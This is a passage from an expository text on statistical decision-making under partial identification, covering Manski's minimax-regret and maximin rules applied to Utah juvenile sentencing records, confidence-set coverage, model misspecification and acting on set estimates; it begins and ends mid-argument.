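Suppose instead that Utah confines nobody, and let $r$ be the unknown share of the confined 11 percent who would have stayed out of trouble at home. The success rate would be

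$$0.89 \times 0.41 + 0.11\,r, \quad \text{which lies between } 0.365 \text{ and } 0.475.$$

The numbers $q$ and $r$ describe different boys under different sentences, so without further assumptions the value of one does not restrict the value of the other. Confining everyone does worst, compared with confining nobody, when $q$ is 0 and $r$ is 1, with a loss of $0.475 - 0.025 = 0.45$. Confining nobody does worst, compared with confining everyone, when $q$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, with a loss of $0.915 - 0.365 = 0.55$. A planner who minimises maximum regret therefore confines everyone, because that choice has the smaller maximum loss.

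With two policies and ranges like these, minimising maximum regret means choosing the policy with the higher midpoint. The midpoints are 47 percent for confining everyone and 42 percent for confining nobody, so a planner using this rule confines everyone. A maximin planner compares the lowest success rates, 2.5 and 36.5 percent, and confines nobody. A planner who assumes that judges sentenced at random, which amounts to setting $q$ to 0.23 and $r$ to 0.41, also confines nobody.

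### Dividing the population between policies

Maximum regret falls by almost half if the planner may confine some offenders and not others. Let $z$ be the share, chosen by lottery, whom Utah does not confine. If confinement is better, the loss falls only on this share and is at most $0.55z$. If confinement is worse, the loss falls on everyone else and is at most $0.45(1-z)$. Raising $z$ increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $z = 0.45$. Maximum regret is then $0.45 \times 0.55$, or about 0.25. Manski showed that, in general, maximum regret at the best split equals $z(1-z)$.

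*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the idea with an invented disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments cures it, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either choice. An agency that splits the community is diversifying, much like an investor who holds both shares and bonds. An individual patient cannot do this, because each patient must take one treatment or the other.

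People object more strongly when the allocation concerns human beings instead of money. Manski reports that the proposal has been controversial because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He answers that everyone starts with the same chance of each treatment, though he concedes that they end up with different treatments. That answer may satisfy many people when the treatment is a scarce medicine, but it is harder to accept for sentencing, where a lottery would lock up 55 percent of the boys and send home others who had done the same thing.

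Splitting a population by lottery has a second benefit if the planner faces a new group each year. The lottery is a randomised experiment, so the first group's outcomes show how each policy works, and the planner can change the shares for the next group. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. Each group receives the split that minimises maximum regret given what the planner knows at the time, so no group gets a worse allocation for the sake of later ones.

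### Adding assumptions one at a time

Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. The law does not provide a way to judge credibility. Manski admits that the concept may defy definition, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". The law clearly ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other. For example, assuming that a number equals 0.23 can't be more credible than assuming that it is at least 0.23.

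The resulting advice is to start with the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes the identified set. Molinari contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher starts from a model that gives one answer and loosens its most doubtful assumptions. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, added assumptions step by step to the Utah records. Besides random sentencing, they considered two models of how judges choose sentences. In the "skimming" model, judges send higher-risk offenders to confinement and the rest elsewhere. In the "outcome optimization" model, judges choose whichever sentence is less likely to lead to a new offence.

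The two assumptions about sentencing narrow the bounds on the Utah totals by restricting $q$ and $r$. If higher-risk boys are less likely to stay out of trouble under either sentence, skimming means that $q$ is at least 0.23 and $r$ is at most 0.41. If judges minimise reoffending, each group did at least as well under the sentence it received as it would have under the other, so $q$ is at most 0.41 and $r$ is at most 0.23.

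| Assumption about judges | Success if all confined | Success if none confined | Maximum regret, confine all | Maximum regret, confine none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–92% | 36–47% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Skimming | 23–92% | 36–41% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Minimising reoffending | 3–39% | 36–39% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Random sentencing | 23% | 41% | 0.18 | 0 |

Each assumption narrows at least one range, but they support different policies. The skimming assumption strengthens the case for confining everyone. If judges minimise reoffending, confining nobody is the better of the two blanket rules, but leaving sentencing to Utah's judges would be better still, because no blanket rule could then beat the 39 percent success rate they already achieve.

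Random sentencing is the extreme case of skimming in which the two groups have the same risk. A planner who moves from assuming skimming to assuming random sentencing therefore makes a stronger assumption, gets an exact answer and reverses the policy. Random sentencing is also incompatible with judges who minimise reoffending, because it implies that the confined boys would have succeeded 41 percent of the time at home, compared with 23 percent in confinement. So two criminologists who accept the same records could recommend opposite laws because they make different assumptions about how judges sentence.

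Manski and Nagin also tried assuming that certain groups of offenders respond to sentences in the same way but face different sentencing practices. Manski's medical example shows how this kind of assumption narrows a range. Suppose three doctors' records, taken separately, put the survival rate under a treatment at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If the three doctors' patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50 to 60 percent. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but the other two alone give the same answer. If the three ranges had shared no value, the assumption that the patients would respond alike would have been wrong.

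### Underdetermination and inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem, called underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one theory. John Stuart Mill pointed out in the nineteenth century that a hypothesis that accounts for everything known is not therefore probably true, since a conflicting hypothesis may account for it equally well. Manski argues in his 2026 paper that partial identification is a mathematical treatment of this problem that philosophers have overlooked. He thinks partial identification comes closest to what the philosopher Margaret Greta Turnbull calls practical underdetermination, in which the evidence now available does not favour one theory over its rivals.

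The match is close but not exact. Current evidence may be inconclusive only because there is little of it, whereas an identified set assumes unlimited data of one kind. The ambiguity it leaves is also less final than the strongest forms of underdetermination, because a different kind of data might resolve it. A randomised trial would reveal the effect of confinement in Utah, though no quantity of ordinary court records could.

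Manski also takes up inductive risk, which the philosopher Heather Douglas defines as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. In her example of research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, tests that produce too many false alarms lead to too much regulation, and tests that miss real harm lead to too little. She concludes that scientists must weigh these consequences when they decide how strong the evidence has to be. They can do this using regret, which weights the chance of each kind of error by the welfare lost.

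Manski mainly disagrees with the idea that a scientist has to accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that doing so is part of the scientific method, and later writers on inductive risk mostly kept that assumption. A planner in Utah can include both the possibility that confinement works and the possibility that it fails in the state space, and choose a policy with both in mind, without accepting either. Manski sees a clean division of labour between society, which decides what counts as welfare, and researchers, who determine which states are possible.

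Rudner could reply that the researcher still has to accept that the true state is on the list. In Utah, ruling out some values of $q$ and $r$ was enough to reverse the policy, so a researcher who decides that random sentencing is credible enough has in effect chosen the sentence. Manski calls the choice of a state space a "meta-decision" that must depend on the context. His approach moves the judgment about values and evidence to where others can inspect it, but somebody still has to make it.

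### Whether such bounds are too wide to use

The most common complaint about identified sets is that they are too wide. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour and suggested calculating the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the figures were too large to be useful. The philosopher Kyle Stanford reports that most philosophers likewise see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence justifies believing more.

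The complaint has a mathematical basis when it concerns comparisons between policies. Manski (1999) proved in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* that bounds on the difference between two treatments always include zero if the researcher makes no assumptions about who received which. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so before anyone collects data the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Data can narrow that range from a width of 2 to a width of at least 1, and any range that wide between −1 and 1 includes zero. In Utah, the success rate without confinement minus the rate with it lies between −0.55 and 0.45. The state can't learn from its records alone which policy is better, however many it collects.

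Manski answers that the planner can still choose sensibly but can't claim that the choice is optimal. The Utah records don't show which policy is better, but they greatly reduce the maximum regret a planner faces. Without them, either blanket rule would have a maximum regret of 1, and an even split would have 0.5. With them, the better blanket rule has 0.45 and the best split about 0.25. But the range is so wide that the choice depends heavily on the planner's criterion, and a maximin planner would treat thousands of boys in the opposite way from one who minimises maximum regret.

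The objection is sometimes right about the widest bounds. The Perry Preschool Project was an American experiment in which 67 percent of the children who attended a preschool programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49 percent of those who did not attend. Manski asked what would happen if a government offered the programme without requiring it. With no assumptions about families or children, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 percent. Both extremes are possible if 16 percent of children would graduate either way, 51 percent only with preschool and 33 percent only without it. The rate would then be 16 percent if every family made the wrong choice and 100 percent if every family made the right one.

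Hardly anyone would plan a school budget around that possibility. If the programme never makes a child less likely to graduate, the range shrinks to between 49 and 67 percent, which a government could use. That assumption is debatable, since a bad preschool could put a child off school, but it is far weaker than assuming an exact number. Starting from the widest range shows how much of the final answer depends on the assumption.

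The source of the width also shows which further research would narrow the range. In the bus survey, the width comes from drivers who didn't reply, and the city can telephone them. In Utah, most of it comes from the 89 percent of offenders whom judges did not confine. Another decade of the same court records would not narrow the range, but a modest trial with randomly assigned sentences, if the courts allowed one, would leave mainly sampling error.

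## Confidence sets and what coverage means

An identified set describes what would remain unknown if the city could survey drivers without limit. A city with a hundred survey forms must also allow for chance, and researchers usually do so with a confidence set. A confidence set comes from a rule, chosen before anyone sees the data, that turns each possible sample $\psi$ into a set of states $S(\psi)$. Let $Q_s$ be the distribution of samples that would arise if $s$ were the true state. The rule has a coverage probability of 95 percent if

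$$Q_s[\psi : s \in S(\psi)] \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

A 95 percent confidence set contains the true state in at least 95 percent of samples, whichever state is true. A confidence interval is a confidence set that forms an unbroken range of numbers.

In the trial with ten bus passes, the three possible states were that 20, 50 or 80 percent of drivers would switch. If the true share is 20 percent, at most four of the ten drivers switch in 97 percent of samples. If it is 50 percent, between two and eight switch in 98 percent of samples, and if it is 80 percent, at least six switch in 97 percent. To build a confidence set, the researcher keeps every state whose range includes the observed number of switchers.

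| Drivers who switch | States in the confidence set |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Few |
| 2 to 4 | Few, half |
| 5 | Half |
| 6 to 8 | Half, most |
| 9 or 10 | Most |

### What the 95 percent describes

Suppose five drivers switch, so the set contains only "half". The probability that "half" is the true state can still be far below 95 percent. Suppose a hundred cities each run this trial, and that few drivers would switch in 98 of them, half in one, and most in one. In a city where few would switch, the trial produces five switchers only 2.6 percent of the time, but there are so many of these cities that they account for most of the trials with five switchers. "Half" is therefore right in only about 9 percent of the trials with five switchers, even though the rule covers the truth in about 97 percent of all trials.

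The 95 percent therefore describes how the rule performs over repeated samples. To say how probable it is that a particular set contains the truth, the planner would need probabilities for the states before seeing the data.

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, compared the statistician with the organiser of a game of chance. The bank has the same probability of losing whichever bet the gambler chooses. Similarly, the rule fails in at most 5 percent of samples whichever state on the list is true.

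Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, mention a useless rule with exactly 95 percent coverage. It ignores the data and reports an empty set 5 percent of the time and the whole state space the rest of the time, so anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains the truth. A good confidence set also has to be small, and the coverage probability doesn't measure its size.

### When the ends of the range are estimates

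An identified set depends on the population and the assumptions, so it stays the same from one sample to the next, while a confidence set changes with every sample. As the sample grows, the confidence set usually shrinks toward the identified set, but no further.

In the city's survey, where 80 percent of drivers reply, the identified set for the share who would switch runs from 36 to 56 percent. Suppose the city has only 100 answers, 45 of them from switchers. It estimates the two ends at 36 and 56 percent, each with a standard error (the typical variation in an estimate between samples) of about 4 points. If the true share were exactly 36 percent, the unwidened estimated range would miss it in about half of all samples, because the estimated lower end would be above 36 percent. To miss it less often, the city has to widen the range at both ends by some number of standard errors.

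The width of a confidence interval depends on what it is supposed to cover. Early methods, such as one that Joel Horowitz and Manski published in 2000, covered the whole identified set in 95 percent of samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed covering the true value instead, wherever in the identified set it lies. Econometricians call these aims set coverage and point coverage. An interval that contains the whole identified set must contain the true value, so set coverage implies point coverage, but the reverse is not true.

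| Answers received | Estimated identified set | 95% interval for the true share | 95% interval for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36–56% | 22.9–69.1% | 20.4–71.6% |
| 100 | 36–56% | 29.5–62.5% | 28.2–63.8% |
| 1,000 | 36–56% | 33.9–58.1% | 33.5–58.5% |

The intervals for the true share add 1.645 standard errors at each end, and those for the whole set add 1.96. By the usual normal approximation, an estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors too high in 5 percent of samples and more than 1.96 too high in 2.5 percent. An interval for the whole set fails if its lower end is too high or its upper end is too low, so each failure can have a probability of at most 2.5 percent.

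But the true share can't be at both ends of a wide set. If it is 36 percent, the interval misses it only when the lower end is too high, because the upper end is 20 points away. The city can therefore let that error occur 5 percent of the time. It doesn't know which end the true share is near, so it uses 1.645 standard errors at both.

### The Imbens and Manski interval

This reasoning breaks down when the identified set is narrow, because the interval might then miss the true value on either side. Imbens and Manski's interval adjusts for the width. Let $\hat\theta_l$ and $\hat\theta_u$ be the estimated ends, $\hat\Delta$ the estimated distance between them, and $\hat\sigma_l/\sqrt N$ and $\hat\sigma_u/\sqrt N$ their standard errors in a sample of $N$. The interval is

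$$\left[\hat\theta_l - C\,\frac{\hat\sigma_l}{\sqrt N},\;\; \hat\theta_u + C\,\frac{\hat\sigma_u}{\sqrt N}\right],$$

where the critical value $C$ solves

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\sqrt N\,\hat\Delta}{\max(\hat\sigma_l,\hat\sigma_u)}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Suppose the true value is at the lower end. The term $\Phi(-C)$ is the probability that the interval starts too high. The other term is the probability that it doesn't stop too low, which is nearly certain when the set is wide. Solving the equation for different widths gives these critical values:

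| Width of identified set, in standard errors | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.960 |
| 0.5 | 1.770 |
| 1 | 1.682 |
| 2 | 1.646 |
| 5 | 1.645 |

When the identified set has zero width, the quantity is point-identified and the formula gives the ordinary 95 percent interval. The change is almost complete once the set is two standard errors wide. In the survey with 100 answers, the set is five standard errors wide.

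A simpler rule is to use 1.645 whenever any answers are missing. For any fixed share of missing answers, the coverage of the resulting interval approaches 95 percent as the sample grows. But however large the sample, coverage can fall close to 90 percent if the response rate is close enough to 100 percent. Suppose the city surveys 1,000 drivers and expects one of them not to reply. The identified set is then a tenth of a point wide, compared with a standard error of 1.6 points, and the interval covers a true value at one end of the set in only about 91 percent of samples. The interval is also about 5.3 points wide, while the ordinary interval with every answer in hand is 6.2 points wide, so the rule gives a narrower interval when the city has less information.

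Econometricians therefore ask for uniform coverage. If $\Theta(P)$ is the identified set when the data have distribution $P$, and $S_N$ is the confidence set from a sample of $N$, the requirement is

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\; \inf_{P}\; \inf_{\theta\in\Theta(P)} \Pr(\theta \in S_N) \ge 0.95.$$

The two inner terms take the lowest coverage over all distributions the researcher allows and all values in each identified set. With a large enough sample, the guarantee then holds approximately, whichever distribution is true. Without uniformity, the sample size needed for reliable coverage depends on the unknown truth, so a planner cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

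Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result relied on an apparently unnoticed condition. The estimate of the identified set's width must become unusually precise as the set shrinks to a point. The bus survey meets this condition because the width is the share of missing answers, and the estimated width is exactly zero when everyone replies. The condition can fail when the two ends of the set come from separate surveys. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, explains that in practice the condition holds only if the estimated upper end can never fall below the estimated lower end, which researchers can check before they see any data. For other cases he devised alternative critical values, and *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear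 Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) uses one of them.

Sometimes the choice between the two targets doesn't matter. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) re-examines the impact of televised debates, where the lower bound on the effect is known to be zero. Only the upper bound needs estimating, so an interval from zero to the estimated upper bound plus 1.645 standard errors covers both the true effect and the whole identified set.

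### A cautious planner and the wrong target

Point coverage gives shorter intervals, and most econometricians have preferred it. Henry and Onatski (2012), in *Set Coverage and Robust Policy*, constructed an example in which it serves a cautious planner badly.

Half of a population are women and half of the population are talented, but the planner doesn't know how talent and gender are related. In one possible state all the talented people are men, and in the other they are all women. The data can't distinguish these two states, so both belong to the identified set. The planner can offer an education programme to women only, to men only or to everyone. Offering it to a talented person is worth $B$. Offering it to someone untalented wastes resources and costs $B$, and failing to offer it to a talented person wastes talent and also costs $B$. Leaving out an untalented person costs nothing. The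 average welfare per person is then:

| Offer the programme to | All talent is male | All talent is female | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | $-B$ | $B/2$ | $-B$ |
| Men only | $B/2$ | $-B$ | $-B$ |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin planner who knew the identified set would offer the programme to everyone. In practice the planner has only a confidence set. If it has 95 percent set coverage, it contains both states in at least 95 percent of samples. In those samples, the planner offers the programme to everyone and expects a worst result of 0, which is the worst result across the identified set.

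With point coverage, each state must be in the confidence set in 95 percent of samples, but the two states can be left out in different samples, so one of them may be missing in up to 10 percent of samples. If the missing state is "all talent is male", the planner sees only "all talent is female" and offers the programme to women only. The worst result then appears to be a gain of $B/2$, but the worst result across the identified set is a loss of $B$. Henry and Onatski note that the argument applies to minimax regret as well as maximin.

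The example is deliberately artificial, but the problem could arise wherever a small change in the confidence set changes the policy. Andrews and Chen reply that the right coverage target depends on how the planner defines loss. Suppose all the talent is male. The set omits this state in at most 5 percent of samples, and in those the planner loses $B$ by offering the programme to women only. In up to another 5 percent of samples, the set omits the false state. The planner then offers the programme to men only, which is the best policy, and gains $B/2$ as expected. If loss depends on the true state, point coverage is enough, because the outcome is worse than the planner expected in at most 5 percent of samples.

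If the planner defines a policy's loss as its worst result anywhere in the identified set, both kinds of omission count as failures, and only set coverage limits them to 5 percent. The disagreement is about whether offering the programme to men only was a mistake when all the talent happened to be male. Henry and Onatski's planner would call it a mistake because no amount of data could have supported the choice. Manski defines welfare in the true state, as $w(c,s)$, so a planner who follows him has reason to prefer point coverage. An authority that must justify its policy to the people it excludes might reasonably want set coverage.

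Some cases call more clearly for one target. Molinari points out that many people give a range when asked how likely a future event is. If their beliefs really are ranges, the average belief is a range too, and there is no single true value for an interval to cover. *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands* (2026) considers a set that arises because readers may want to weight the same effects differently. It suggests that covering the whole set may be stricter than necessary there, since each reader probably cares only whether the interval contains the number he or she wants.

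### The cost of leaving out the truth

Under either target, a coverage probability measures how often the confidence set omits the truth but not how much harm the omission does. Manski's objection to hypothesis tests therefore applies here too, and he illustrates it with an invented cancer drug. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment and would live either a third of a year or five years with the new drug. With the conventional error rates, a trial has a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the drug and a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. A wrong adoption loses two thirds of a year of life and a wrong rejection loses four years, so the largest expected loss is 20 percent of four years, or 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates would cut it to 0.2 years.

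A 95 percent confidence set may omit either state in up to 5 percent of samples. Applying the same limit to both errors is better than the conventional test, but it ignores how much harm each error does. If doctors act on the states that remain, omitting the state in which the drug works can lead to an average loss of 0.2 years of life, six times the loss from omitting the state in which it fails.

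### Why 95 percent

The theory of confidence sets gives no reason for choosing 95 percent coverage, and the choice can change a decision. Suppose the city thinks free travel is worthwhile only if at least 30 percent of drivers would switch. With 100 answers, the 95 percent interval for the true share starts at 29.5 percent and the 99 percent interval at 26.7 percent, so neither rules out a harmful result. The 90 percent interval starts at 30.9 percent, so an analyst who prefers 90 percent coverage would report that free travel is safe.

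In his *Econometrica* paper, Manski expected it to be "productive to abandon the conventional practice" of fixing the coverage probability in advance, which he compared with fixing the error rate of a test. He left open what level a planner should use instead. His general approach implies comparing the regret that different levels would lead to and using the one that performs best. A planner could do this before seeing the data, and probably should, since someone who picks the level afterwards can pick the one that supports a favourite policy.

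A conventional level does have a practical advantage, because researchers publish intervals for many readers and can't know what each will decide. Andrews and Chen point out that a published confidence set lets people with different problems, including ones the analyst never thought of, work out guarantees for their own choices. But a reader with higher stakes can't get more protection from a single 95 percent interval. Researchers could help by publishing intervals at several levels.

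### When the model is wrong

A confidence set built from a model has guaranteed coverage only for the states in the model space. Suppose that only 20 percent of drivers would switch, but the analyst has ruled out "few" using an assumption borrowed from another city. The analyst's confidence set can then never contain the true state, so its actual coverage is zero. In 38 percent of trials with ten drivers, at most one driver switches, which is too few for either remaining state. The set is then empty, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. In the other 62 percent of trials, the set contains only "half". With the full list of states, the same samples would usually have given "few, half", so the wrong assumption makes the result look more precise.

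Stoye calls such results "spuriously precise". Suppose the city assumes that drivers north and south of the river behave alike. The northern data give an estimated lower bound of 53 percent and the southern data an upper bound of 44 percent, each with a standard error of 3 points. The bounds cross, which suggests the two groups differ. Yet moving each bound outward by 1.645 standard errors produces an interval from 48.1 to 48.9 percent. A reader who sees only the interval might think the city knows the share almost exactly. Stoye notes that the best available test of the assumptions in this setting checks only whether such an interval is empty, so it would not reject them here.

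Stoye also calculates the ordinary 95 percent interval around an average of the two bounds, weighted by their precision. He then reports the union of the two intervals, in this example 44 to 53 percent, which is never empty or absurdly short. When the model is wrong, though, the reported interval covers a value called pseudo-true, the one that comes closest to fitting the data under the false assumptions. Stoye admits that it may not be clear why anyone should care about that value.

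Other researchers have looked for ways to report how badly a model fits. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) develops confidence sets for a pseudo-true set in models that predict several possible outcomes. One can also assume a limit on how wrong the model can be and compute the identified set under that limit. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) shows that, in the setting it studies, this set becomes narrower as the model fits worse, and proposes confidence intervals that widen instead.

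These methods help only when data can show that the model is wrong, and some assumptions cannot be tested with any data. If the city assumes that answers are missing at random, 10,000 answers give a 95 percent interval of 44 to 46 percent. But if every driver who did not answer switched, the true share is 56 percent. The city could not detect this error from the survey, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

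Manski's definition of coverage avoids the problem in principle because it requires 95 percent coverage in every state the planner thinks possible, not only in those the model allows. Meeting this requirement usually takes a wider set and more computation.

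## Choosing a policy over a set of estimates

A confidence set contains the states that a sample has not ruled out, but the planner still has to pick a policy. The simplest way to use the set for that choice is to treat it as if it contained every possible state. Manski calls this an as-if decision with a set estimate. It extends as-if optimization from a single estimate to a set.

The researcher uses the sample $\psi$ to compute a set of states $S(\psi)$, and the planner puts $S(\psi)$ in place of the state space $S$. The three criteria then become

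$$\max_{c \in C} \int w(c,s)\, d\pi_\psi(s),$$

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \min_{s \in S(\psi)} w(c,s),$$

$$\min_{c \in C}\, \max_{s \in S(\psi)} \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\psi$ is a probability distribution that the planner places on the states in the set. If the set holds only one state, all three give the same answer as acting on that estimate.

Suppose three of the ten drivers with free bus passes switch to the bus. The 95 percent confidence set is then "few, half", so the planner stops considering "most". Across the two remaining states, the worst results are 0 for keeping the fare, −3 for halving it and −6 for free travel, so a maximin planner keeps the fare. The largest regrets are 5, 3 and 6 respectively, so a planner who minimises maximum regret halves the fare.

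### What Manski proposed

Manski's *Econometrica* paper spends about a page on the idea of choosing a policy over a set of estimates, which he calls "obvious, but rarely applied". He says a planner could use either an estimate of the identified set or a confidence set. He applies the estimated identified set to prediction and to treatment choice. He calls decisions with confidence sets "a topic for future research", and an earlier draft left open what welfare they would produce. He therefore does not recommend acting on a 95 percent confidence set or show that doing so works well.

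In Manski's own applications, the planner estimates the ends of the identified set and does not widen them to allow for sampling error. The midpoint predictor for the bus survey works this way, as does a rule for dividing a population between two treatments. For the Utah records, minimising maximum regret meant leaving 45 percent of the offenders unconfined. This equals the percentage of boys in the records who either stayed out of trouble without being confined or reoffended after confinement. A planner with only a random sample of the records can use the corresponding percentage in the sample.

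Manski proved that this rule also solves Wald's full problem, at any sample size. The sample share is correct on average, and expected welfare depends only on the average share, so the planner does as well in expectation as someone who knew the complete records. Manski notes that a larger sample therefore doesn't improve the guarantee. A single boy's record would give the same guarantee, although the planner would then give every boy the same sentence. Expected welfare doesn't reflect how much the outcome would vary between samples.

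Others had considered acting on confidence sets before 2021. In 1977 Neyman wrote that the user of a confidence interval might "act on the assumption" that it contains the truth. Andrews and Chen cite Goldfarb and Iyengar in 2003 and Henry and Onatski's work on cautious planners as early examples of such decisions. Manski analyzed the practice within Wald's framework, which lets economists judge it by the welfare it produces.

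### The saving in computation and its price

A planner who follows Wald has to decide in advance what to do after every sample that might occur. With ten drivers there are eleven possible counts of switchers, so with three fares there are $3^{11}$, or 177,147, possible rules. The planner would compute the expected welfare of each rule in each state. Someone who acts on a set estimate looks only at the sample that occurred and compares the three fares, using welfare itself instead of its average over samples. Manski also mentions an intermediate approach, suggested by Gary Chamberlain in 2000, that drops the states outside the set but still chooses a whole rule and averages over samples.

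Discarding states has a drawback, because they remain possible. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, writes that shrinking the state space to a confidence set "is not justified in Wald's theory". Unlimited data can rule states out, but a sample usually only makes some look less likely. If few drivers would switch, a sample with six switchers is unlikely but possible, and Wald's planner counts the harm the rule would do after such a sample.

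The example of the ten drivers is small enough to measure the loss. These are the choices that follow from the 95 percent confidence sets:

| Drivers who switch | States in the set | Maximin over the set | Minimax regret over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Few | Keep the fare | Keep the fare |
| 2 to 4 | Few, half | Keep the fare | Halve the fare |
| 5 | Half | Free travel | Free travel |
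| 6 to 8 | Half, most | Free travel | Free travel |
| 9 or 10 | Most | Free travel | Free travel |

The maximin rule applied to the confidence set has a maximum regret of 1.88 million dollars a week over repeated samples, and the minimax-regret rule has 1.97 million. Acting on the point estimate, the single most probable state, leads to free travel whenever at least four drivers switch, and its maximum regret is 0.86 million. Both rules do worse here than the point estimate on maximum regret, the measure Manski prefers.

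Minimising regret over the confidence set works badly when few drivers would switch. In that case, between two and four of the ten drivers sampled switch in 59 percent of samples, and the city then halves the fare at a loss. A sample with two switchers is about seven times as probable if few drivers would switch as if half would, but the confidence set includes both states without recording that difference.

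The results also depend on the coverage level. With 80 percent sets built in the same way, the minimax-regret rule's maximum regret falls to 1.33 million, and the maximin planner now makes travel free at four switchers, as a planner using the point estimate would. This is one invented case with three states, but it is consistent with Manski's suspicion that planners should not fix coverage at 95 percent.

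A maximin planner gains from using a confidence set because the data can then change the policy. Such a planner keeps the fare whatever the data are if they consider the whole state space, but a confidence set can leave out the state in which few drivers would switch.

### An argument against committing to a rule in advance

Wald's guarantee also has a weakness. *Producing Policy Recommendations* stresses that the guarantee applies to the method of producing a recommendation, not to the particular recommendation the planner receives. A rule that does well on average may still give bad advice after some samples.

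Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, take an example from Stoye. Of 1,000 patients who receive the old treatment, 550 recover, and of 100 who receive the new one, 99 recover. The recovery rates are 55 and 99 percent, and the standard error of the difference is under 2 points. When a coin flip decides each patient's treatment, the rule that minimises maximum regret selects the treatment whose recoveries exceed half its patients by the larger number. That excess is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the old treatment.

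Assigning 1,100 patients by coin toss would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the mistake hardly affects the rule's average performance. But that would not reassure a doctor who had those results. A planner who minimised regret over a confidence interval for the difference would choose the new treatment.

Milder versions of the problem occur in real data. In a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, researchers told about half of 500 Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then recorded which men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 others. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041, but a planner following the full minimax-regret rule would withhold the information. Lim and Park found 18 such subgroups, with effects significant at the 5 percent level in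 2 and only at the 10 percent level in the other 16. In all 18, minimising regret over an interval led to providing the information. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so some of the apparent benefits may be due to chance.

Lim and Park conclude that planners may reasonably want a procedure that they would still follow after seeing the data. Acting on a set estimate has this property because the planner decides only after seeing the sample. This property doesn't remove the losses in the fare example, which came from the choice of set.

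### Two policies that tie at the point estimate

The criterion for choosing a policy can matter more than the set of estimates it is applied to. Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2022), in *Structural models for policy-making*, show this with two invented policies whose results depend on one unknown parameter $\theta$. Policy 1 produces $\exp(\theta)$ and policy 2 produces $29.08 - 3\theta$, where higher is better. The estimate of $\theta$ is 3, with a standard error of 0.75, which gives a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.76 to 4.23.

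| Value of $\theta$ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | 5.8 | 23.8 | Policy 2, by 18.0 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | Tie |
| 4.23 | 68.7 | 16.4 | Policy 1, by 52.3 |
| Average over the interval | 25.5 | 20.1 | Policy 1, by 5.4 |

A planner who acts on the point estimate has no reason to prefer either policy. A maximin planner chooses policy 2, because its worst result is 16.4, compared with 5.8 for policy 1. A planner who minimises maximum regret chooses policy 1, because it can fall short of the better policy by at most 18.0, while policy 2 can fall short by 52.3. Policy 1 is also better on average if every value in the interval is equally likely.

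The criteria disagree because Policy 1 gains far more when $\theta$ is high than it loses when $\theta$ is low. Maximin ignores those gains, while the other two count them. An interval a tenth as wide would produce the same three choices, so in this case the disagreement doesn't depend on the confidence level.

Using the set instead of the point estimate can also change the choice when the policies are not tied. If the estimate were 3.2 with the same standard error, policy 1 would lead by 24.5 to 19.5 at the point estimate, but the maximin planner would still choose policy 2, because its worst result is 15.8, compared with 7.1 for policy 1. If the estimate were 2.9, policy 2 would lead by 20.4 to 18.2, but minimising maximum regret would favour policy 1, whose maximum regret is 18.8, compared with 45.8 for policy 2.

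### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose a planner must either adopt a programme or withhold it. Withholding is worth 0. The estimated effect of adopting is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.8, so the 95 percent interval runs from −0.57 to 2.57.

The worst result of adopting is −0.57, so a maximin planner withholds the programme. This planner adopts only if the whole interval lies above zero, which amounts to a one-sided significance test. If a programme has no effect, a planner using a 95 percent interval has a 2.5 percent chance of adopting it. The interval shrinks as the confidence level falls, and at just under 79 percent its lower end rises above zero and the planner adopts.

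Regret gives a different answer. If the interval extends a distance $h$ either side of a positive estimate $\hat\tau$, the two largest regrets are

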